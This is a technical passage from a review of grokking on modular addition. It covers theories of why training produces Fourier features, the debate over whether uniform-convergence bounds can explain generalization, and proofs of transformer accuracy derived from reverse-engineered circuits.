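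In the squared-error experiments, networks with stronger weight decay also generalized from less data. As with Power and colleagues' similar finding, this may only mean that weight decay helped the networks generalize before training ended, since they trained for just 2,000 steps. Penalizing the memorizing circuit alone would test efficiency directly, and separable neurons would make that easier, but the researchers applied weight decay to the whole network.

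### Comparing the accounts

Bertolotti and Cazzola reviewed these explanations along with several others. They found good evidence against the idea that a network moves randomly among solutions that fit the training data until it reaches one that generalizes. On a related task, Barak and colleagues found no lucky starting points and no gain from running many copies at once. Bertolotti and Cazzola consider the remaining explanations "not mutually exclusive" and think they may operate at different stages. Lazy training could lead a network to memorize, regularization could later weaken the memorizing circuit, and rounding errors could lengthen the delay. They see little evidence against lazy training as a cause of the delay, but say it gives limited insight into what makes a network generalize afterwards.

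They also cite an experiment by Golechha in which networks grokked under negative regularization, which pushes the weights to grow. Like Truong and colleagues' runs at fixed norms, this shows that a falling norm isn't essential. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) similarly presents a theoretical model in which the delay can persist without weight decay.

A survey compares experiments that differ in task, network and loss, so it can't show how much each mechanism contributes to any one delay. More systematic experiments have begun to appear. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026), Manir and Rupa found that regularization and optimization matter more for grokking than architecture does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that weight decay may control most of the delay in one experiment, while the amount of data or the time needed to organize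 the embedding controls it in another. If so, two networks may need different explanations even if their accuracy curves show the same flat stretch and late jump.

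## Why does training produce Fourier features in the first place?

Explanations of the delay before generalization mostly assume that a Fourier solution exists for training to find, but they don't explain why the solution should consist of waves. *Where Do Features Come From?* (Edelman, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the puzzle by asking what time it will be five hours after 9 o'clock. One could count up hour by hour, add 5 and subtract 12, remember the answer, or picture a clock and turn its hand. All four methods give 2 o'clock, but networks trained on modular addition repeatedly learn something like the clock method.

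Wang and colleagues distinguish a reverse question from a forward one. The reverse question is which circuit a trained network runs and which parts of that circuit support generalization. The forward question is why gradient-based training on the given data should produce that circuit. For modular addition, reverse-engineering has largely answered the reverse question. This doesn't settle the forward question, because the fact that waves can represent addition does not mean training must find them.

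### The largest margin for a given amount of weight

One approach is to work out what the best possible solution looks like and leave aside how training gets there. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, do this using the margin. On a single pair of numbers, the margin is the right answer's logit minus the highest wrong one. The margin of the whole network is the smallest of these:

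$$h(\theta) = \min_{(a,b)}\left[f_{a+b}(\theta,a,b) - \max_{c\neq a+b} f_c(\theta,a,b)\right]$$

Larger weights give larger margins, so margins can be compared fairly only between networks with the same norm. Wei and others proved earlier that as the penalty on the weights approaches zero, the margin of the solution with the lowest penalized loss approaches the largest available at its norm.

This is close to what Varma and colleagues call efficiency. A maximum-margin network is the most efficient one, judged by the training example on which it does worst. Varma and colleagues assume that an efficient generalizing circuit exists but don't say what it should look like, which can be worked out by calculating the maximum margin.

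Morwani and colleagues study a network with one layer of squaring neurons. Each neuron has a weight $u_a$ for every first number, $v_b$ for every second number and $w_c$ for every answer, and it adds $(u_a+v_b)^2 w_c$ to the logit for $c$. They penalize the weights with an unusual norm, called $L_{2,3}$, which is based on the sum

$$\sum_i \left(\|u_i\|^2+\|v_i\|^2+\|w_i\|^2\right)^{3/2}$$

over all neurons. The reason for the power of 3/2 is that doubling a neuron's weights multiplies its output by eight. Ordinary weight decay would only quadruple the penalty, which favors a few huge neurons over many modest ones. The sum above also grows eightfold, so large neurons have no advantage.

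The theorem applies to networks with at least $4(p-1)$ neurons, where $p$ is the modulus, and to a training set that contains every pair. In any network with the largest margin, each neuron's three sets of weights are waves with the same frequency. Their phases satisfy the relation that Gromov used in his handwritten networks, and every possible frequency appears in at least one neuron.

The proof first considers how far a single neuron raises the right answer above the wrong ones on average. Up to a constant, this is

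$$\sum_{j\neq 0}\hat u(j)\,\hat v(j)\,\hat w(-j)$$

where $\hat u(j)$ is the strength and phase of frequency $j$ in the weights $u$. Each term multiplies three strengths, while the limit on the neuron's weights applies to the sum of their squares. Suppose a neuron divides that allowance equally between two frequencies. Each then contributes $(1/2)^{3/2}$, or about 0.35, of what it could have contributed alone, so together they reach only 0.71. A neuron does best with one frequency.

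However, the network with the largest margin spreads its neurons over every frequency, because the margin depends on the highest-scoring wrong answer. On the 7-hour clock, the cosine score at a single frequency puts the right answer 1.17 above the average wrong answer but only 0.38 above the highest-scoring one. Averaging the scores over all three frequencies keeps the first lead at 1.17 and raises the second to 1.17, because all the wrong answers now tie.

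In experiments with moduli 23 and 71, networks trained with the $L_{2,3}$ penalty approached the margin that the theorem gives, and almost all the strength of each neuron's weights was at one frequency. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU neurons trained with an ordinary penalty on squared weights, but their weights were only slightly less concentrated. The strongest frequency typically accounted for about 90% of the squared strength of a neuron's input weights.

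The prediction that every frequency appears fits the evidence less well. It matches McCracken and colleagues' finding that plain networks with one hidden layer use every frequency, but Nanda and colleagues' transformer used only 5 of 56. Morwani and colleagues also proved a similar theorem for permutations of up to five objects, in which each neuron uses one representation and the network uses every representation except the trivial one. Chughtai and colleagues' networks, however, used only some of these representations.

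The theorem also doesn't show that training finds the best solution. Morwani and colleagues constructed a network that gets every pair right without concentrating on a few frequencies, and wrote that such solutions "have lower margin and thus are not reached by training". That conclusion goes further than the theorem, which shows only that these solutions are not the best. Varma and colleagues found that networks trained from random weights on small training sets did not reach the lowest possible loss, so we can't assume that training reaches the optimum.

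### Frequencies competing inside a neuron

He and colleagues track a network's weights during training. Their main experiments train networks with 512 ReLU neurons on all 529 pairs modulo 23. Their theory is for squaring neurons that start with small weights. A neuron's random initial weights are a mixture of all 11 frequencies. For each frequency, let $\alpha$ be its strength in the neuron's input weights and $\beta$ its strength in the output weights. Let its misalignment $D$ be twice the input phase minus the output phase. After training, only one frequency remains strong in the neuron, and its misalignment is zero.

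While the weights are small, the network gives all 23 answers nearly equal probability. The gradient then becomes much simpler, and each frequency in each neuron develops almost independently of the others:

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}\approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D$$

At the same time, the misalignment moves toward zero, faster when the strengths are larger. Alignment and growth therefore speed each other up. A small early lead can also become very large. If two perfectly aligned frequencies start with strengths of 1 and 1.1, with input and output weights in balance, the first will have reached only about 10 by the time the second reaches 100.

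He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, in which a frequency's ticket is its starting strength and misalignment. They prove that if all frequencies in a neuron start equally strong, the best-aligned one comes to dominate with high probability. "Competition" is a slightly misleading word because, in these equations, one frequency outgrows the rest without any of them holding another back.

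The lottery explains why runs with different random seeds can end with different frequencies in the same neuron, but not why a transformer would use only five frequencies. In Nanda and colleagues' main network, 433 neurons each responded mainly to one frequency. If a separate, independent lottery among 56 equally likely frequencies had determined each neuron's frequency, every frequency would almost certainly have appeared in at least one neuron. Something must link a transformer's neurons, and the shared embedding matrix is a plausible candidate because every neuron receives the input numbers through it.

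He and colleagues show that while the weights are small, lowering the loss is approximately the same as raising the average margin, which is the right answer's logit minus the average logit. Morwani and colleagues prove that a single-frequency neuron is the best way to raise the average margin, and He and colleagues show how a neuron comes to have a single frequency. Using several frequencies across the network has no advantage for the average margin, but neurons end up with different ones because they start from different random weights.

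A squaring activation makes the theory easier but works poorly in practice. A few neurons that happen to start well aligned grow much faster than the rest and dominate the output, as one would expect when doubling a neuron's weights multiplies its output by eight. ReLU networks train more reliably, but their waves are less pure because training also pushes a neuron with main frequency $k$ toward multiples of $k$. He et al. prove that the push toward the multiple $rk$ is weaker by a factor of about $r^2$, so the main frequency remains dominant.

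*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes a different order of events in networks whose neurons use a squaring activation. The network as a whole learns frequencies one at a time, starting with the strongest in the input. Training slows near a point where the gradient is almost zero, until another frequency has grown enough to reduce the loss. The neurons again end up in groups that share a frequency but differ in phase.

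### Waves from the statistics of the data

He and colleagues write the weights as sums of waves from the outset. They can do this because any list of numbers is a sum of waves, but someone who had never seen a trained network would have no particular reason to choose waves. Wang and colleagues try to derive the choice from the training data.

They show that when the weights are small, the largest terms in the gradient depend on the data only through certain probabilities, such as the probability of each answer given the first number alone. In the complete addition table, the first number alone doesn't help predict the answer. If it is 3, for example, every sum is equally likely. The corresponding terms therefore cancel, and only those that depend on both numbers remain.

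These terms depend on which second numbers and answers go together. If the first number is $x$, each second number $y$ occurs with the answer $x+y$. Written as a matrix, this is $S_x/P$, where $P$ is the modulus and $S_x$ shifts a list of $P$ numbers by $x$ places around the clock. Shifting by $y$ places and then by $x$ is the same as shifting by $x+y$:

$$S_xS_y=S_{x+y}$$

The order of the shifts makes no difference, and for matrices of this kind that guarantees a shared set of eigenvectors, which are lists that each shift only multiplies by a constant. If shifting a list by one place multiplies it by $\omega$, each entry must be $\omega$ times the one before. After $P$ steps the list is back at its start, so $\omega^P=1$. The lists with this property are

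$$F_r(s)=\frac{1}{\sqrt P}\,e^{-2\pi i rs/P}$$

These are the waves of the Fourier transform, written as complex numbers to combine cosine and sine. Shifting a wave changes only its phase, so these gradient terms can strengthen a wave or shift its phase but can't change its frequency.

For a single neuron, let $U_r$, $V_r$ and $W_r$ be the strength and phase of frequency $r$ in the weights for the first number, the second number and the answer. With weight decay $\lambda$ and a positive constant $C$, they change as follows:

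$$\dot U_r\approx C\,W_r\overline{V_r}-\lambda U_r \qquad \dot V_r\approx C\,W_r\overline{U_r}-\lambda V_r \qquad \dot W_r\approx C\,U_rV_r-\lambda W_r$$

The dot means the rate of change, and the bar reverses the sign of the phase. The equations for frequency $r$ contain no other frequency. As in He and colleagues' account, the phases align and the strengths grow at an increasing rate.

The equations also show what weight decay does. Suppose the phases are aligned and all three strengths equal $x$. Then

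$$\dot x\approx Cx^2-\lambda x$$

which is positive only if $x$ is greater than $\lambda/C$. A frequency that starts below this threshold fades away, and one that starts above it grows faster and faster until the approximation no longer holds. Doubling the weight decay doubles the strength a frequency needs at the start. Wang and colleagues prove a more general version for unequal strengths and phases. If several frequencies in a neuron pass the threshold, the fastest dominates, and if none does, the neuron dies out.

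They tested this on networks with 2,000 neurons and GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, using the partly mislabeled training set for addition modulo 113. The weights of most neurons shrank almost to zero. The weights that grew became concentrated on one frequency, and their growth was driven mostly by the correctly labeled pairs.

As the comparison with squared error showed, these networks generalized with a weight decay of 0.0001 or 0.0005 but not without any. At 0.001, training failed altogether, as one would expect if the threshold is then too high for any neuron to survive. The threshold explains less well why the network needed any weight decay. Without weight decay, the threshold is zero and the same equations would still let one frequency dominate each neuron, but the network got no unseen pair right. The memorization must come from terms that the equations leave out.

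Changing the activation function also tests the derivation. The terms that remain in the gradient depend on the function's curvature at zero, so a network whose activation has no curvature there shouldn't learn addition this way. Networks with tanh, which is nearly straight around zero, generalized very poorly, and linear networks could hardly fit the training set. Squaring and ReLU both worked well with suitable weight decay, although the derivation doesn't strictly cover ReLU, which has a corner at zero.

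Wang and colleagues also compared the simplified equations with real training on the complete table modulo 7, using the same starting weights for both. About half of the 50 neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted it correctly for 93% of those. Guessing among the three possible frequencies would have been right about a third of the time.

### A prediction for XOR

If the waves come from the data, a different operation should produce different features. Wang and colleagues tried bitwise XOR on the numbers 0 to 63. The XOR of two numbers has a 1 wherever their binary digits differ, so 5 XOR 3 (101 and 011) is 6 (110). The matrices for this operation also share eigenvectors, known as the Hadamard basis. Each eigenvector is a list of pluses and minuses. One, for example, has a plus for each number with an even number of 1s in binary and a minus for the rest.

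They predicted that the weights would take on these patterns, and found that each neuron that grew during training did concentrate on one pattern. This is a better test than explaining waves that were already known. But it doesn't favor their theory over the margin argument, because XOR meets the conditions of Morwani and colleagues' theorem for groups, which implies the same patterns of pluses and minuses. Still, two different arguments lead to the right features for a task other than addition.

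The data may also help explain why Mallinar and colleagues found similar structure in kernel machines. The circulant matrices that their method learned are combinations of shifts, so the eigenvectors of these matrices are the same waves. The shifts are a property of the addition table, and any method that learns from the table might learn them. A lottery among a neuron's starting weights can't explain the kernel result, because a kernel machine has no neurons, and neither can Wang and colleagues' equations, which describe gradient descent on a network's weights.

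### When no input is unseen

All three derivations start from the complete table. Morwani and colleagues' theorem requires every input pair, He and colleagues analyze training on every pair, and the shift matrices describe the complete table without errors. Edelman and colleagues say that they chose this setting "for simplicity" and that they are not trying to explain why grokking occurs.

The simplification matters because a network trained on every pair has no unseen pairs to generalize to. A lookup table of all the answers would be as accurate as the Fourier algorithm, so the derivations show that training favors waves even when memorizing would work equally well. The preference can't be a response to performance on unseen pairs, because there are none here and no training procedure would measure performance on them if there were.

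This suggests how the answers to the forward and reverse questions might combine. If training on part of the table produces the same waves as training on all of it, the algorithm explains why the network gets the missing pairs right. Generalization would then be a by-product of a tendency to produce waves that exists for other reasons. But Nanda and colleagues' failed runs on small training sets suggest that training on part of the table does not always produce the waves. Gromov lists a minimum amount of training data as one of the characteristic features of grokking, and an argument that assumes the complete table can't explain this minimum.

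The missing pairs also affect the proofs. In Morwani and colleagues' sum over frequencies, different frequencies stay separate only when $a$ and $b$ take every combination of values. By Varma and colleagues' argument about dataset size, the network with the largest margin should also be one that memorizes once there are few enough pairs. The full-table theorem doesn't show at what number of pairs this change occurs.

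### Getting back to partial data

One way to close the gap is to test whether the theorem's conclusions hold when networks are trained on partial data. In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) extended the margin theorem to sums of $k$ numbers. The extended theorem requires $2^{2k-2}(p-1)$ neurons. They then trained a network with 2,944 neurons to add four numbers modulo 47, using half of the 4.9 million combinations. The neurons settled on single frequencies and covered all 23 almost evenly, as the theorem predicts for training on the complete table. Half of this table is still about 2.4 million examples, so the experiment shows that the result can hold when data is missing, but not how much can be missing.

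He and colleagues trained a network on 75% of the pairs modulo 23 with a weight decay of 2, and divided training into three stages, the first of which is memorization. Both numbers pass through the same input weights, so the network can't distinguish 3 + 5 from 5 + 3. By the end of this stage, around step 2,200, it got all the training pairs right, along with their mirror images in the test set, which gave it a test accuracy of about 70%. It failed completely on pairs that weren't in the training set in either order.

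However, the neurons were already developing waves. Each had a leading frequency, with noise at the others, which He and colleagues call a "perturbed Fourier solution". Here, the circuit that memorizes the training pairs is largely a noisy version of the one that later generalizes, rather than a separate circuit that gets replaced.

In the second stage, the leading frequencies kept growing while weight decay removed the noise, and test loss dropped sharply. The overall weight norm was still rising, so this improvement didn't come from a falling norm. From about step 10,000, the training loss was too small to drive much change. Weight decay then slowly shrank the weights, and test accuracy rose gradually to 100%.

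These stages are an interpretation of measurements. The proofs by He and colleagues cover how the waves grow when training uses every pair, but they don't show that weight decay must remove the noise when some pairs are missing.

Wang and colleagues do give a mathematical argument for partial data. Suppose training uses a randomly chosen share $\rho$ of the pairs and a share $\alpha$ of those have random labels. Leaving aside weight decay and smaller terms, they show that the gradient equals $1-\alpha$ times the gradient for the complete, correct table, plus a sampling error. Averaged over all the training sets one might have drawn, the error is zero. With a learning rate of 1, its variance is at most of the order of

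$$\frac{1-\rho+\alpha}{\rho P^3}\,(g^2m^2+q^2m^4)$$

where $m$ is a limit on the size of the weights, and $g$ and $q$ are the slope and curvature of the activation function at zero. The error disappears with a complete, correct table. With correct labels, the formula allows an error about three times as large for 30% of the pairs, the share in Nanda and colleagues' main run, as for the 80% that Wang and colleagues used.

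In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the cosine similarity between the full-table approximation and the real gradient reached 0.9, even though the training data lacked a fifth of the pairs and had some wrong labels. This result is the most direct link between the full-table theory and generalization. It means that training on most of the table moves the weights in roughly the same direction as training on all of it would.

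There are reasons to doubt that the theory explains generalization by itself. An average over possible training sets is little help when a network trains on one set thousands of times, because the same pairs are missing at every step and their absence keeps pushing the weights in the same wrong directions. The first part of the error is also proportional to the size of the weights, while the useful part of the gradient is proportional to the square of their size. The theory needs small weights, but the smaller they are, the larger this error can be relative to the useful part of the gradient.

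The first part of the error also suggests how memorizing might begin. If 3 + 5 is missing from the training set, the answer 8 never occurs when the first number is 3. The network can reduce its training loss by making 8 less likely whenever a 3 appears, which is the wrong adjustment for the missing pair. This could be why test accuracy in He and colleagues' run fell from 5% to zero early in training. For a while, the network also failed on every training pair whose mirror image was missing from the training set, as expected if it favored the answers that occurred most often with each number.

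Finally, the formula changes smoothly with the share of training pairs, so it doesn't explain why networks fail below some minimum. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024), by Mohamadi and others, addresses that question more directly. It estimates that a network needs about $p^{5/3}$ pairs, ignoring slowly growing factors, and its experiments support this. The complete table has $p^2$ pairs, so the share needed falls as the modulus grows, roughly halving when the modulus grows eightfold.

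For modular addition, theory explains fairly well why training on the complete table produces waves, and there is good experimental evidence that training on enough of the table does too. None of the three derivations follows ordinary training on part of the table from random weights, through memorization, to the Fourier algorithm. A proof that did would connect the theory to the experiments.

### Circuits as targets for theory

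Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, see work of this kind as part of a new science of how training shapes networks, which they call learning mechanics. They compare learning mechanics to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. They think much of classical deep learning theory used data too simple to resemble what real networks learn from. They also think reverse-engineered circuits give theorists better-defined things to explain, and the Fourier features of modular addition are one of their examples.

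The history supports them. Nanda and colleagues found the Fourier features before Morwani and colleagues proved that these features maximize the margin. The proof works by guessing a solution and then verifying that no other does better, which is far easier when somebody has already looked inside a trained network. In practice, the reverse question may therefore have to be answered first, even though its answer doesn't settle the forward one.

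Simon and colleagues also think that theory can help interpretability by explaining how mechanisms form and when assumptions about them hold. Like Saphra, they compare training to evolution, which is needed to make sense of much of biology. For modular addition, the forward theories have already done some of this by explaining why a neuron should have one frequency and why its phases should match. Researchers had only observed these patterns when reverse-engineering the networks.

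Extending this to ordinary data is much harder. Wang and colleagues could write down the relevant statistics because addition has an exact rule, whose symmetry gave rise to the waves. Nobody can write down a comparable rule for telling cats from dogs in photographs. Simon and colleagues list among their open problems which statistics of natural data networks learn from, whether training generally favors simple functions, and how to define a feature precisely. They also expect their theory to fail in many "small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases", and modular addition may well be such a case.

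## How do statistical explanations of generalization differ?

A circuit explains generalization through a network's internal workings. Researchers in statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from samples, don't consider those workings and treat a learning method as something that picks one function from a set, called the hypothesis class. They then work out how far that function's training error can be from its true error.

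### One guarantee for a whole class of functions

Take a single function $h$ that somebody chose before drawing the $n$ training examples. Its training error is then an average over a random sample, like the result of an opinion poll. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this average is off by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$\Pr\left[\,|L_D(h)-L_S(h)|>\varepsilon\,\right]\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

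This doesn't apply to a trained network, because training selected the network for its low error on that same sample. If a thousand people each guess ten coin flips, one of them will probably get all ten right, and that person will be no better than anyone else at guessing the eleventh.

The solution is to limit the chance that any function in the class $H$ is misleading. That chance is at most the number of functions, $|H|$, times the chance for one function. Setting the product equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the simplest uniform convergence bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

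$$|L_D(h)-L_S(h)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The guarantee holds for all the functions at once with the stated probability, so it covers whichever one training selects, even if training selects it for its low training error. It doesn't require knowing how training works or what the examples look like.

For addition modulo 113 with 3,830 randomly chosen training pairs and 95% confidence, the bound depends heavily on the class. (The inequality also holds when no pair can appear twice in the sample.)

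| Class | Number of functions | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A single function | 1 | 0.022 |
| $xa+yb+z$ modulo 113, for any whole numbers $x$, $y$, $z$ | 1,442,897 | 0.048 |
| Every function from pairs to answers | $113^{12{,}769}$ | 2.8 |

A limit of 2.8 is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. Getting the limit below 1 would take more than 30,000 examples, and the whole table has only 12,769. A better formula wouldn't help much, because the class includes a function that is right on every training pair and wrong on the other 8,939. That function's gap is 0.70, and no valid guarantee for the whole class can be lower.

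The second class contains addition, with $x=y=1$ and $z=0$, and other rules of the same form, such as $5a+17b+3$. If a network computes one of these rules and makes no training errors, the bound limits its true error to 4.8%, or about 617 wrong answers, all on unseen pairs.

Even this bound is far too loose. Two different rules of this form agree on at most 113 pairs, so a rule that fits all 3,830 training pairs must be addition. The general bound doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the number of functions in the class, not on how much they differ from one another.

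### Choosing the class before seeing the data

Someone who knows the Fourier circuit has a good reason to pick the small class, because a circuit of the same kind, with different angles for the numbers, could compute any rule of the form $xa+yb+z$. But the guarantee is valid only if the choice of class doesn't depend on the training sample.

Suppose a researcher waits until training is over and then declares that the class contains only the function the network learned. The formula gives 0.022. It would also give 0.022 if the researcher did the same for a lookup table that stores the training pairs and answers 0 to everything else. The table's training error is zero, but its true error is about 69%. The formula fails because the sample determined which function went into the class.

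Researchers can also give every function a weight in advance, with the weights adding up to 1. The term $\ln|H|$ then becomes $\ln(1/q(h))$, where $q(h)$ is the weight of the function that training returns. If we divide half the weight equally among the rules of the form $xa+yb+z$ and the other half equally among all functions, the limit for a rule in the small class rises only from 0.048 to 0.049, and the limit for a lookup table stays at about 2.8. Allowing for the possibility that the network does something else therefore barely raises the limit for these rules, as long as we assign the weights before seeing the data.

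A circuit found in one network can legitimately suggest the class for another network trained on a fresh random sample. We would still have to show that the new network's function belongs to that class, which requires knowing the network's outputs on pairs outside its training set. With modular addition, anyone who knew those outputs could compare them with the correct sums and wouldn't need the bound.

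### Can bounds of this kind explain deep learning?

Large networks can fit random labels, so the class of all functions they can represent is too large to give a useful bound on generalization error. Researchers have therefore tried to restrict the class to functions that training produces, usually by limiting some measure of the weights' size. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that bounds based on this smaller class can also fail to explain generalization.

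They first trained five-layer networks on images of handwritten digits, using different numbers of examples. With every tenfold increase in training examples, test error fell by a factor of about 2.7. But the published bounds they calculated rose by a factor of nearly 5, because the weights moved further from their starting values when there was more data to fit. This problem was smaller when each training step used more examples.

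Their second argument is a proof about a simple linear classifier. Each input has a few coordinates that reveal its class and very many that contain only random noise. The classifier learns the right weights for the informative coordinates. Its weights for the noise coordinates are a sum of the noise in the training examples, where each example's noise is added or subtracted depending on its label. The noise in a new input is almost uncorrelated with that sum, so the classifier gets nearly all new inputs right.

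If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and change nothing else, the classifier gets all of the altered examples wrong, although a random draw was just as likely to produce them as the originals. A uniform bound has to hold for nearly all possible samples and for every classifier that training might return, so it can't exclude such pairings. Even if the class contains only these classifiers and their true error is at most $\varepsilon$, the tightest uniform bound is still at least $1-\varepsilon$.

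Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network got every moved point wrong, though it did well on ordinary test points. They conjecture that large networks learn a function that is simple overall but has tiny irregularities around the training examples. The irregularities hardly affect test error, but they make the uniform guarantee useless.

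Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that uniform convergence can still explain part of the result. They compare the learned function $h$ with a simpler surrogate $g$ and split the gap into three parts:

$$L_D(h)-L_S(h)=[L_D(h)-L_D(g)]+[L_D(g)-L_S(g)]+[L_S(g)-L_S(h)]$$

Uniform convergence has to cover only the middle part, the surrogate's own gap. For linear regression with more features than examples, for instance, the surrogate is the solution that the same method would have found if the labels had contained no noise. A different argument has to bound the other two parts. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) returns to the spheres example and analyzes why the network fails on the altered points, using an exact formula for a network trained by gradient descent.

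Nagarajan and Kolter considered a surrogate for the classifier in their own example: the same classifier without its noise weights. The surrogate has a good guarantee, but they object that this doesn't fully explain why the original classifier works. The objection is fair if the surrogate is used alone. Negrea and colleagues' formula addresses it by making the remaining difference between the two classifiers explicit, although someone still has to show that this difference is small.

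The negative result applies only to bounds on the gap in both directions, and Nagarajan and Kolter say that it doesn't rule out success for uniform convergence when training includes explicit regularization such as weight decay. Most reverse-engineered modular-addition networks were trained with weight decay, so uniform convergence might still work for them.

### Small weights and enough pairs

In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi and colleagues give a statistical explanation of grokking on modular addition. For two-layer networks with squaring neurons, they prove one result about why the networks fail to generalize at first and another about why they later succeed.

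The first result concerns lazy training, in which a network's features hardly change. The network receives numbers as bare symbols, so training doesn't depend on which symbol stands for which number. If someone relabeled the first numbers, the second numbers and the answers in the addition table, using a separate code for each, a network starting from random weights would on average do exactly as well as on the original table. Addition is therefore as hard for the network as any version of it scrambled this way.

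A lazy network can't adapt its features to the table it is trained on, and Mohamadi and colleagues prove that no single set of features works for all the scrambled tables unless the training set contains at least a fixed share of all the pairs. Below that share, the network's expected squared error is at least half that of a network that always outputs zero. They also prove that in a version of the task where the network classifies whether a triple $(a,b,c)$ satisfies $a+b=c$, a wide enough lazy network can fit its training examples, so it can memorize them without being able to generalize.

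This lower bound applies to squared error, not accuracy. The right answer can have the highest logit even if all the logits are far from their targets, and Mohamadi and colleagues leave open whether accuracy must also be poor.

Their second result covers every network with small enough weights. They measure size by the largest single weight, because theoretical work suggests that Adam and AdamW, the optimizers in many grokking experiments, favor solutions for which this is small. Suppose that we rescale a network until its largest weight is 1, and that on every training pair the right answer still leads by an amount roughly proportional to the modulus $p$. If the number of neurons is also proportional to $p$, then with high probability the true error is at most about

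$$\sqrt{\frac{p^{5/3}}{n}}$$

The table compares how many examples the two kinds of network need, leaving out constants and slowly growing factors.

| Task | Possible examples | Lazy network needs at least | Small weights suffice with about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the sum of $a$ and $b$ | $p^2$ | A fixed share of $p^2$ | $p^{5/3}$ |
| Judge whether $a+b=c$ | $p^3$ | A fixed share of $p^3$ | $p^2$ |

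For a modulus of 113, $p^{5/3}$ is about 2,640, or a fifth of the table. The missing factors could change this number greatly, so the theorem doesn't predict how many pairs a particular network needs. But it explains why the share needed should fall as the modulus grows, which a description of the finished circuit can't do.

The guarantee would apply to nothing if no network with small weights could add. Mohamadi and colleagues showed that one can by building it from waves, drawing on Gromov's handwritten weights and the circuit that Nanda and colleagues found. Their network has $8p$ neurons and no weight above 1. Reverse engineering therefore contributed to the statistical proof only by helping to supply an example of a network that meets the conditions. The guarantee applies to any other network that meets them, whatever algorithm it runs. Mohamadi and colleagues note that, in their experience,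 gradient descent didn't seem to find Gromov's particular solution. That would matter for an explanation based on his weights, but their guarantee doesn't require training to find that solution.

The theorem does not address whether training leads to such a network. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this by training networks on $2p^{5/3}$ pairs with a very weak penalty on the largest weight. As their explanation requires, the largest weight did not grow with the modulus. In both two-layer networks and a small transformer, the features barely changed before the model fitted the training set and changed a great deal afterwards. However, Kumar and colleagues found that Nanda and colleagues' transformer stopped behaving like a lazy network early in training, so the account of the first stage may not hold for every network that groks.

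The result resembles the efficiency account, since in both, a network with small weights can't fit enough pairs while following a wrong rule. But Mohamadi and colleagues prove a theorem about error on unseen pairs without dividing the network into a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one.

### Turning a circuit into a proof

Researchers can also use a circuit to prove claims about a network's accuracy. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for small transformers that output the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. The researchers trained 151 networks from different random seeds, each with one attention head and no MLP layer. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

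The networks all work in much the same way. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as it would give the next smaller number, then copies the numbers in proportion to these weights. The largest number therefore usually dominates the output.

Each proof consists of a program and a general argument. The program calculates a number from a network's weights, and the argument shows that this number can never exceed the network's accuracy, whatever the weights are. Wu and colleagues state the same requirement explicitly in their work on permutations. A false explanation of a network may make the guaranteed accuracy uselessly low, but it can't make it too high.

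Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such programs, which rely on the circuit to different degrees. One uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. Because of this, a network that is right on certain simple lists, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other, must also be right on any list that combines them. The program then has to check on the order of $64^3$ cases instead of $64^4$. Shorter proofs use more of the circuit, such as the fact that the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its own size.

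| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ |
| Check only the simple lists | 95.31% | $2^{25}$ |
| Use more of the circuit | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third proof's guarantee drops much further. One of its steps relies on the fact that some components barely vary with one of their inputs. Without this step, the guarantee falls to 34.9% for about the same amount of computation. Gross and colleagues also tested their approach on 604 networks trained on lists of other lengths.

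The guarantees are low because the researchers have to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out favors the wrong answer as much as possible, whereas an ordinary ablation would simply remove it. Small errors then add up quickly. The attention scores, for instance, depend on a product of several matrices. Simplifying each matrix separately and assuming that the errors combine in the worst way gives an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, which would be a serious obstacle for networks with many layers.

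The leftover part may even be useful, as Yip and colleagues found in their transformers for addition modulo 59, which use the Pizza method. Most neurons have a weaker second wave at twice their main frequency. Its contribution favors the right answer most strongly when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite on the circle, where the Pizza method is weakest. If we explained the networks using only the main frequencies, we would treat this useful contribution as noise.

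### Extending the proofs to other networks

Yip and colleagues also tried to prove that the neuron layer computes the integral they had identified. They calculated an upper limit on the error directly from the weights, without running the layer on every input. For the four key frequencies of their main network, the limit was between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, while the actual error was between 3% and 5%. They attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of how the errors of neighboring neurons cancel. The limit covers only one layer, so it doesn't yet establish the accuracy of the whole network.

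The strongest guarantees for networks with a layer of neurons are still those Wu and colleagues proved for permutations, and proving them required a new, detailed explanation of that one task.

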